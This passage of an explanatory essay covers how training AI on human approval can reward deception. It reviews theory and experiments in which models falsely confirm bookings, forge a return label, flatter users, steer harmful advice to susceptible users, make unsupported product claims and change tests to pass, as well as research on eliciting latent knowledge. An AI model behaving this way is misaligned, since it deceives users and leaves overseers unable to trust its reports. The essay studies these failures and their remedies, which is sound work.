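The proof that RLHF optimizes *J_obs* requires a given result to always produce the same observation. If the log sometimes lost lines at random, the fitted scores would no longer exactly match the evaluator's average apparent returns. A little randomness probably wouldn't remove the incentive to hide errors, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

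Real people also don't choose according to the formula. Lang and colleagues expect this to make matters worse, and they give an example in which no pattern of choices would make RLHF favour the best option. Suppose an agent has three options, *a*, *b* and *c*. Option *c* is the best, but it occasionally produces the same outcome as *a*, and the evaluator can't tell its usual outcome from that of *b*. If her choices favour what she sees in both those cases, RLHF selects *b*, which produces it every time. If they favour *a*, RLHF selects *a*. If her choices are exactly balanced, all three options score the same.

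### An evaluator who learns what the agent does

The model also treats the evaluator's beliefs as fixed, so she interprets a silent log the same way whatever policy the agent has learned. In the CUDA task, an agent that always hides its errors leaves a silent log only when it has failed. An evaluator who worked this out would set *h* to 1, and the agent would no longer benefit from hiding errors.

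Lang and colleagues prove that *J_obs* equals *J* for an ideal reasoner who knows the agent's policy exactly. They consider such a reasoner unrealistic, since someone who knew that much could judge the policy without looking at any results. Real evaluators are probably somewhere in between. They may become suspicious after finding a few hidden failures, but they have to keep revising their suspicions because training keeps changing the policy.

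*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a person who knows how her assistant behaves. She can stay well calibrated even if the assistant withholds information, so that what she thinks is 80% likely happens about 80% of the time. Withholding information makes her less certain without misleading her. Even an assistant that fully shares her goals may do best by withholding something. It may do so to signal a fact that only it knows, to find out what she prefers, or to simplify a decision that she would get wrong with all the information. A missing log entry is therefore not enough to show deceptive inflation.

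### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces probabilities over sequences of events with beliefs about features, such as whether the installation worked. It does this because nobody looking at a long log assigns a probability to every sequence that could have produced it. The 2024 model is a special case of the new one. The paper describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball could count their approval as support for grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

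This version also covers people who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof that is too hard for her. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the observations are varied enough that every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of those beliefs. The weights can be negative, so she needn't be right about any single observation, as long as the developers know how she is wrong.

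The difficulty is finding out what people believe. Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to build the belief model from a large AI model. Li and colleagues object that hand-specified belief models, as in the 2024 paper, don't carry over to open-ended conversation. The objection seems right for now, because the CUDA task has eight possible results while an ordinary conversation has far too many to list.

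### What the evaluator learns later, and what the agent tells her

*RLHS* (2025) criticizes the 2024 model for counting only what happens during the interaction. A user who plans a week's work around a CUDA installation whose failure was hidden may suffer much more harm from following that plan than from the failure itself. *G* could include this later harm, but the evaluator would still give feedback before it occurred.

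Lang and colleagues also leave out anything the agent says about its own work. The log depends only on what happened on the computer, but many AI systems report their results in words. The researchers mention an AI system that manages someone's investments and tells the owner that the investments are growing when they aren't. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) considers a supervisor who sees only a system's text. If an invented answer reads the same as a well-founded one, both change the system in the same way during training, so this feedback can't teach it to prefer the well-founded answer.

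Asking the agent what it did wouldn't fully solve the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback based only on an agent's behaviour can't guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback is correct. This is because an agent that says whatever people would judge to be true could earn the same feedback in training as an honest one.

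## What AI systems trained on approval have been found to do

Lang and colleagues' theorem does not establish how often RLHF selects a policy that looks good but is bad. That has to be determined by experiment, and one of the first experiments produced such a policy.

### The robot hand

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on a person's choices between pairs of video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule for backflips by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

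Lang and Forré discuss another of these robots, a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and the object instead of grasping it, which looked much the same on a flat image. The researchers training it solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

This is deceptive inflation, but there is no sign that the robot intended to deceive. It first moved at random, and training reinforced the movements that people preferred. The same method taught the other robot to do a real backflip, presumably because people can see from a video whether a robot has turned over.

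### Four explanations of a false report

Unlike the robot hand, a chatbot can claim that it has finished a job. If the claim is false, approval may not be the cause. Suppose the orchard is dead and the caretaker tells Ana that it is alive. He may have made a *plain error*, for instance by looking over the wrong wall. He may be *flattering* her by agreeing with her opinion, and would have said the trees were dead if she had been sure they were. He may be *indifferent to the truth* and say whatever sounds good. Or his report may be *learned deception*, meaning that he knows the trees are dead but says otherwise because such reports have been rewarded before.

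These explanations overlap, because flattery concerns how a speaker's claims relate to the listener's opinions, while indifference concerns how they relate to the speaker's own beliefs. Training on approval could produce either, as well as deception. Plain error is easier to set apart. *AI Deception* distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a system produces nonsense or departs from its source material. It argues that hallucination reflects a lack of ability and that the system gains nothing from the listener's response.

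Each explanation predicts something different when researchers change one feature of the situation and keep the rest fixed.

| Explanation | What researchers change | What they should find |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | How good the system's evidence is | Good evidence removes most false claims |
| Flattery | What the user thinks or hopes | The claims follow the user |
| Indifference to truth | What the system believes | The claims stay much the same |
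| Learned deception | What training rewards | Rewarding approval produces more false claims than rewarding correctness, though the system knows the facts equally well |

Each of the main studies has made only one or two of these comparisons. An experiment that made all of them on one system could distinguish between the explanations.

### Convincing answers to hard questions

Before 2024, researchers who studied misleading AI had mostly induced the behaviour on purpose, for example by instructing models to deceive people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF would produce it even when nobody was trying to induce it. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other,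 it wrote a program to solve a problem.

For the questions, the reward came from one of two scoring models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other was built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, since a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

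Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs, without knowing whether the model had produced an output before or after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The researchers sampled 250 items for each task.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved |
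|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. The arguments had become more coherent and their invented evidence more believable.

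Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the same items. These models gave more correct outputs, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs from them than from the models trained on approval. This comparison, the most relevant to learned deception, suggests that the choice of reward, rather than further training as such, made the wrong answers persuasive, but it doesn't show that the models knew their answers were wrong.

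Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the experiment in their 2026 paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They went through the original code and found that the scoring models never saw the passage, so these models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training saw only about the first 480 tokens, which left out the information it needed in 86–88% of cases. It could seldom work out the right answer, so it could improve almost nothing except its persuasiveness.

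Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it stayed at around 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the score rose. So in this setting, training on approval mainly made the model better at the task once it and its judge could see the full passages.

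This considerably weakens the original finding but doesn't refute all of it. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Their improved model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers were. They also didn't retrain the models in the other two settings, though they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. That is true of some real evaluators, but few developers would knowingly hide a question's source from both the model and the judge. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens when a judge can't check the answers than about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

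### Users who reward the wrong answer

Chandna and colleagues accept that approval can reward deception. They distinguish paid annotators, who judge answers for a developer, from ordinary users, who rate answers to their own questions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied users' ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a model that its developer had trained to be safe. They let it talk to users simulated by another AI model, trained it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

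In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error. The user saw only the assistant's messages and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often falsely confirmed the booking. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as though it hadn't tried to book anything. This closely resembles the hidden CUDA error, except that here the assistant could also lie in words.

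A simple mistake is unlikely, because the assistant could see the tool's error message and had rarely misbehaved before training. Flattery doesn't fit well either, because a false confirmation isn't agreement with anything the user thinks. Learned deception is therefore the best explanation, at least in the functional sense used in *AI Deception*.

In other conversations, which resembled therapy, some simulated users gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged a harmful habit, while the rest preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the assistant learned to recognize them from their profiles and to encourage the habit only with them. It didn't need to be told that they were gullible, since the researchers got the same result when the profiles differed in other ways.

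Average scores can easily miss harm to a small group of users. If 2% of users are susceptible, and an assistant gives harmful advice to all of them and nobody else, then 98% of conversations look fine. In the experiment, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training. It also still behaved appropriately with the users who preferred sensible advice, which shows that approval doesn't always reward bad advice.

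Williams and colleagues also had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, like a caretaker who hides the death of the trees for Ana's sake. The researchers point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these justifications don't show that the model meant well. Training had rewarded the advice, and the justification may have been only a by-product of that training.

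The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers instructed them to reward harmful answers, so the results show what training does with such users but not how common they are. The 2% finding makes this less of a problem, because a small share of such users would be enough to produce the effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Evidence from real users came in spring 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

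OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small example shows how a modest change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 10. If approval has a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

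- honest answer: 10(1 − *w*) + 5*w* = 10 − 5*w*
- flattering answer: 6(1 − *w*) + 10*w* = 6 + 4*w*.

Training favours the flattering answer when the weight *w* is greater than 4/9, or about 0.44. Raising *w* from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore doesn't change which answer training favours, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 does. The numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

The checks before release didn't prevent the problem. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company released it. Such trials look at users' ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use the product. The trial therefore had the same weakness as the new training signal, and a model that had learned to please users was bound to do well in it.

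In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The episode is important because it happened in a widely used product and nobody intended it. It is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be, because OpenAI made several changes together, including some to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and didn't report the effect of leaving out only the ratings. It is also evidence of flattery, not of false reports about finished work.

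### Do people prefer flattery?

Ratings can teach a model to flatter only if people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when it involved deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair it.

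In the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants nevertheless rated the quality of flattering answers 9% higher on average, both when they read about an imagined situation and when they talked to the model about a conflict. They also had more confidence in the flattering model's ability and integrity. So the flattery pleased them and also made them overestimate the source.

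Many people still choose a flattering system when they can compare it with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging system, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering system was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the roughly 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice, a difference that a developer who recorded only the choice would miss.

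Users don't always prefer a more flattering assistant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an "objective" version and with mildly and strongly flattering ones on everyday tasks. The ordinary assistant had the highest average ratings for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while the objective one scored 3.76 and 3.73. The odds of losing confidence were also about five times as high for people who used the objective version, although this estimate is imprecise.

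The extra flattery gained nothing on either measure. That would be good news if the ordinary assistant were a neutral starting point, but it may already have been flattering enough for most users. Cheng and colleagues found that current models endorse people's actions much more than other people do. The low ratings for the objective version are harder to discount, and they suggest that a developer who tried to remove flattery would lose approval, at least at first.

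### Claims that stop depending on the truth

The most detailed evidence on factual claims, as distinct from flattery about the user's opinions and actions, comes from *Machine Bullshit* by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025). The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They tested two small models from RLHS, an earlier project on hindsight feedback, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

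The models acted as shopping assistants. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or didn't say. Each condition had 1,200 scenarios. The table shows how often one of the models, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the feature was present.

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
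|---|---|---|
| The feature was present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature was absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Since the three conditions were equally common, one can calculate how informative a positive answer was to a customer. Before RLHF, the assistant had good grounds for 87.5/(87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8), or about 73%, of its positive claims. After RLHF, the share was 97.8/(97.8 + 84.5 + 67.9), or about 39%. Meanwhile, the ratings improved, and more than 80% of responses got the top score.

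To find out whether the models had become confused or had stopped reporting what they believed, Liang and colleagues also asked them multiple-choice questions about the products. They took the probability that a model gave to an answer as its degree of belief, *p*, and compared this with its explicit claim, *y*, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their "Bullshit Index" is

BI = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. Suppose a model gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two others a probability of 0.1. If it affirms the first two and denies the others, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, *r* is −1 and the index is again 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on his beliefs as closely as an honest person's do. If it affirms one statement from each pair, *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

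RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The models' beliefs didn't become much less accurate, but their claims depended less on those beliefs. This is good evidence that plain error isn't the main explanation for the change.

The index is weaker evidence for indifference as opposed to deception, because a deceiver can also score close to 1. A caretaker might know exactly which of his clients' orchards are dead and tell nearly all of the clients, with a few random exceptions, that their trees are thriving. He is deceiving them, but his claims have almost no correlation with his beliefs, so his index is close to 1, the same as for someone who never looks. The direction of the false claims is more informative. Someone who didn't care either way might wrongly deny that a feature was present as often as he wrongly affirmed it. After RLHF, the assistant almost never wrongly denied a feature but wrongly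 affirmed one most of the time, which is what one would expect if approval had rewarded good news.

The researchers also estimated how much different kinds of misleading language lowered the value of customers' purchases. The estimated harm from paltering, which means using literally true statements to mislead, nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale. By then it was more harmful than claims made without evidence.

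Paltering increased by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios, but by only about 8% in a wider set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant. People also disagreed a great deal about which answers were misleading, so the smaller figures deserve some caution. The models were small even for 2025, and the study doesn't show that larger ones, trained on a mixture of rewards, would change as much.

### False reports of finished work

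As people began handing whole tasks to AI agents, which can use software on their own, they often saw only the agent's report. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with one AI model as the worker and another as its supervisor. The worker had to complete 14 connected tasks for a start-up company, such as estimating its market and planning a launch. A task was complete once the supervisor's satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, reached a set level. The researchers occasionally introduced a difficulty, such as the loss of survey data.

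A third model then read the whole exchange and looked for deception. Across 11 models, it found more deception when the pressure was higher, and the amount varied widely between models. Deception was associated with lower trust from the supervisor, even when the work still looked good. If the deception caused the drop in trust, it was often a poor strategy, and the worker's behaviour can't be explained simply by its success with that supervisor. The deception may have been a habit from earlier training, or a mistake about what would work.

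*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, using a record of what each agent had actually done. The agents worked in a simulated set of everyday applications, such as email, shopping and payments. The researchers turned 257 ordinary tasks into 477 versions with some kind of pressure, such as a damaged file, a limit on searches, or a message from someone in authority that conflicted with the user's request. An honest report was always possible. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also one of the nine models tested, compared each agent's report with the record and gave three separate verdicts, which the researchers combined.

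| Model | Release | Runs with a clear verdict | Deceptive reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 459 | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 468 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 414 | 15.0% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | September 2026 | 465 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 466 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 465 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 466 | 2.1% |
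| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 405 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 472 | 0% |

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its search limit while clearing out an inbox and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the requested songs to a playlist but didn't remove the others it was meant to remove. It then marked the task as complete and mentioned only the additions.

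These percentages come from situations that the researchers designed to tempt the agents, so they don't show how often agents misreport their work in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also uncertain because 72 of its runs had no clear verdict. It had 7 deceptive reports among the other 405, but if all 72 had been deceptive, which is unlikely, its rate would be 79/477, or 16.6%. The same calculation for Claude Opus 5 gives 5/477, or about 1%, so its result is much more certain.

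Zhang and colleagues took care not to count honest failure as deception. An agent that failed its task still passed the test if it admitted the failure, and the judge could treat a tool's response as known to the agent only from the agent's next turn. The judge had to show that an agent already knew something before finding that the agent had concealed it, but a finding of falsification required only an explicit claim that the record contradicted. About 83% of the deceptive reports that the researchers classified were falsifications, so some of them could be careless errors or indifference to truth, as when GLM 5.3 FlashX made up tool outputs and return numbers. The benchmark can establish that a report was false and that the agent had the means to know this, but not always that the agent did know.

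It also can't show that training on approval caused the false reports, because it doesn't compare different kinds of training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all used RLHF, yet their models' rates of false reporting range from 0% to almost 25%. Each company's newer model had a lower rate than its older one, though the models also differ in size and purpose. Whatever part approval plays in their training, it evidently doesn't make frequent false reports inevitable.

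One task shows how a score could encourage deception. A user asked for help returning a cabinet and wanted the email with the return label forwarded to a friend, but the attached label was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file with the label's filename, sent it to the friend and reported that it had forwarded the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task, so training on that score would have rewarded the forgery.

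## Ways to tie the score back to the facts

Delaying the rating is one of several ways to make a score depend more on what happened and less on what somebody believes. The forged return label would have fooled the user only until the friend tried to print it. If the user had rated the agent the next day, the rating would probably have been much lower, and an agent trained on such ratings would have had less to gain from forgery.

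### Rating the result later

When a customer rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation, she doesn't yet know whether the television she chose has the resolution she needs, so her rating depends on what the assistant has led her to expect. *RLHS* proposes showing evaluators the outcome before they give feedback. Making real people live with bad advice would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers had an AI model simulate the customer's decision and its outcome. A model standing in for the customer then judged the whole episode.

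In their shopping task, a simulated customer's benefit is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy a product without the required feature. If they buy a suitable product, the benefit is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid. When the researchers trained a small model on immediate ratings, its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit was −0.71. When they trained the same model on hindsight ratings, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but the average benefit was higher, at 0.18.

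The researchers also tested two assistants on 200 people, who had to find a product with a certain feature but couldn't see the products' features. Participants questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
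|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings did not show that one assistant was much worse. They correlated with real benefit among people who used the assistant trained on hindsight, but no correlation was detected among people who used the other assistant. So a first impression can be informative as long as nobody has trained the assistant to improve that impression.

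In the orchard example, delaying payment raises *q*, the chance that Ana finds out about the deception before she pays. If she pays the caretaker after her spring visit, he has little reason to stage photographs. But delaying payment by a year doesn't raise *q* if she never visits.

*RLHS* includes a theorem about how long to wait. Suppose the benefit at each step can vary by at most *R*, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. If evaluators see only the first *N* steps after the conversation, a comparison between two systems is wrong by at most

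γ^(*N*+1) × *R* / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, this is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The theorem limits the error from consequences that arrive too late, but not from consequences that nobody ever notices.

For an extreme case, suppose the traveller in Parfit's example pays an agent to find the stranger the best treatment, and never hears of her again. His rating of the agent after ten years will be based on the same evidence as his rating on the first day. The human study contains a milder version, since people who didn't buy a product got no further information. If an assistant had wrongly told them that no product had the feature, they would have missed a suitable one and had no reason to lower their rating.

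A simulation can do better here, because it can show an evaluator something that the traveller would never learn. The rating then depends on the simulating model's version of the facts. *RLHS* argues that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulation, because its answers to the customer don't affect the simulation's accuracy. When the researchers simulated outcomes with the assistant's own small model instead of a much larger one, the benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This is encouraging, but the researchers had generated the products themselves, so questions about the products' features were easy to settle. If a simulation overrated some medical treatment, training would favour that treatment even though nobody had distorted anything.

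*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the customer's next message as hindsight instead of a simulation. If she complains that the assistant ignored an instruction, the same model reassesses how probable each word of its answer is, given her complaint. Words that become less probable probably contributed to the mistake. This feedback is easy to collect because people complain without being asked. But her message is still a report of what she believes, so if she believes a false booking confirmation, she will probably reply with thanks.

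### Checks that don't go through the user

The traveller may never find out whether the stranger recovered, but her hospital could. If he paid the agent according to the hospital's records, he wouldn't need to find out himself. Similarly, Ana could pay a surveyor to count the living trees and base the caretaker's pay on the count.

The surveyor needn't come every year. If care costs 60 and the penalty for deception is 200, he only needs to visit slightly more than one year in five. With a penalty of 1,000, one year in eighteen is enough. This assumes that the surveyor always notices dead trees and that the caretaker can't predict his visits.

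This approach suits computer programs because a developer can run them to see whether they work, but a test can miss faults it wasn't written to check. Wen and colleagues' programming models had to pass only two simple tests, and people ended up approving more of their faulty programs. Likewise, a count of living trees wouldn't reveal that a caretaker had quietly replaced Ana's mother's trees with new ones. Somebody has to decide which facts to check, and a mistaken belief about what matters can distort the score as much as a mistaken belief about the result.

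An optimizer may also interfere with the check. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) rewarded two small models for writing programs that passed tests. The models could change the tests, though Wu and Tang did not suggest it. Their early attempts at cheating mostly failed, and both models turned to solving the problems. When honest solutions earned too little, both went back to changing the tests and succeeded. When the problems were easier, one of the models kept solving them honestly.

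This fits the orchard formula, in which deception becomes more attractive as honest work takes more effort. Wu and Tang created the loophole deliberately, and they point out that developers can usually deny a model access to its tests. That is good advice for programming exercises, but it is harder to follow when an agent works among the people and records that its inspectors rely on, like a caretaker who gets to know the surveyor.

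Many desires have no suitable check. For example, Ana wants her brother to have forgiven her, and no surveyor can establish whether he has. She could have someone ask him, but his answer would be another report.

### Asking the system what it knows

An agent that stages a photograph usually has information that the photograph hides. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how people could get this information out of an AI system. They imagine a system that guards a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault, often in ways too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge the predicted videos. Some sequences result in a thief replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera, but the video looks just as good as when the diamond is safe.

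To predict the video correctly when a thief tampers with the camera, the system's internal calculations must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter" that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers could train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it would keep answering correctly in harder ones.

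But two very different reporters could do equally well in training. A *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | The diamond | It is there | It is there |
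| A thief openly takes it | An empty pedestal | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | The diamond | It is gone | It is there |

People can supply reliable answers only for cases like the first two, in which the reporters give the same answer. If people occasionally mislabel a case, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. And if developers used the human simulator's answers to choose between plans, they would again be selecting plans that fool people.

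More cameras would help, especially if they watched one another. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that defeats them all. They also think it's dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

Friedl and colleagues have since put the argument in mathematical form. They prove a stronger result for imperfect feedback than for perfect feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, then every system that does as well as possible on that feedback in all circumstances will report the evaluator's beliefs instead of its own. The result about perfect feedback shows only that the feedback can't rule out a human simulator, not that such training usually produces one. It also applies only to training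 that judges systems by their behaviour, so it leaves open methods that look inside them.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a police technique to find which answer a model recognizes as correct. In the original technique, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gives a model a question with several possible answers and reads the recognized one from its internal states. Across eight models, this method identified the recognized answer with 70% to 87% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. The signal stayed strong when a model concealed an answer it knew, but disappeared when researchers had removed the knowledge.

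So a model's internal states can reveal something its answers hide. But we can measure the accuracy of a method for reading those states only on questions whose answers someone already knows, and on those questions the truth is also what well-informed people believe. Good results therefore don't establish whether the method would detect the missing diamond or the belief a person would form from the video.

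*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use what a model has learned about evaluators. During training, the researchers vary the evaluator from poor to good and tell the model how good the current one is. When they use the model, they prompt it to answer as if the evaluator were ideal. This could work if the model learns the general difference between satisfying a careless judge and satisfying a careful one. However, no real evaluator is ideal, so nobody can directly check those answers.

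In 2021, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. ARC has continued to study it. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the task as distinguishing predictions in which the diamond really stays from predictions in which it only appears to. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano describes the current plan to explain in detail how a network produces its good behaviour in training and use the explanation to predict when that behaviour will stop. Such an explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

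Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of this kind exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is practical at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The diamond problem is still unsolved, though researchers now understand much better why feedback alone isn't enough.

### Giving the system a goal in the world

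Developers could make the diamond's safety the system's goal instead of asking it about the diamond. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) describes an agent that judges its success using a model of its environment, which it must first learn from its actions and observations.

Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and considers them reasonably happy. A film about happy dogs wouldn't make him think his own were any happier, because he would know it was a film. Since he wants his dogs to be well, he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false idea of how they are.

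He gives a simple example in which the agent could use a delusion box but does better without it. A switch in the environment is either on or off. Every fourth step, it takes a new position at random, and it stays there until the next change. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. By watching the switch, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and has to guess on the other, so its average score is

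¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875.

If the agent replaces its observations with invented ones, it loses track of the switch and scores only 0.5. It therefore keeps watching. In a perfectly predictable environment, it could stop once it had learned the pattern, because it would have nothing left to find out. Hibbard acknowledges that his two examples don't prove that such agents never deceive themselves.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more general proof for agents whose goal depends only on the underlying state of the world, though Hibbard thinks his own proposal is different in spirit. The paper also points out that an agent that has to learn what its goal should be may be tempted to influence the evidence. A caretaker who cared about giving Ana what she wants, and not just about her confidence, would have no use for old photographs, but he might still encourage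 her to say that she wants only two or three trees. What people say and believe therefore affects the score again, this time as evidence of what they want.

Developers must also tell the agent which part of its model to care about. They can't point to that part in advance, because the agent hasn't learned the model yet. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions, pictures and recordings, and letting it look for whatever matches them. He notes that they might match nothing. The agent could also find the wrong match. Pictures of Ana's orchard fit a convincing set of photographs as well as they fit a healthy orchard, so an agent could learn to maintain the photographs.

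### When a desire has no counterpart

John Wentworth extends this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People often want things they can't observe. Someone might want a woman who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, without ever finding out whether she is. Like Parfit's traveller, he wants it to be true, not merely to believe it. But "a happy life" is an idea in his understanding of the world, and an AI system with a different understanding may have nothing that corresponds to it.

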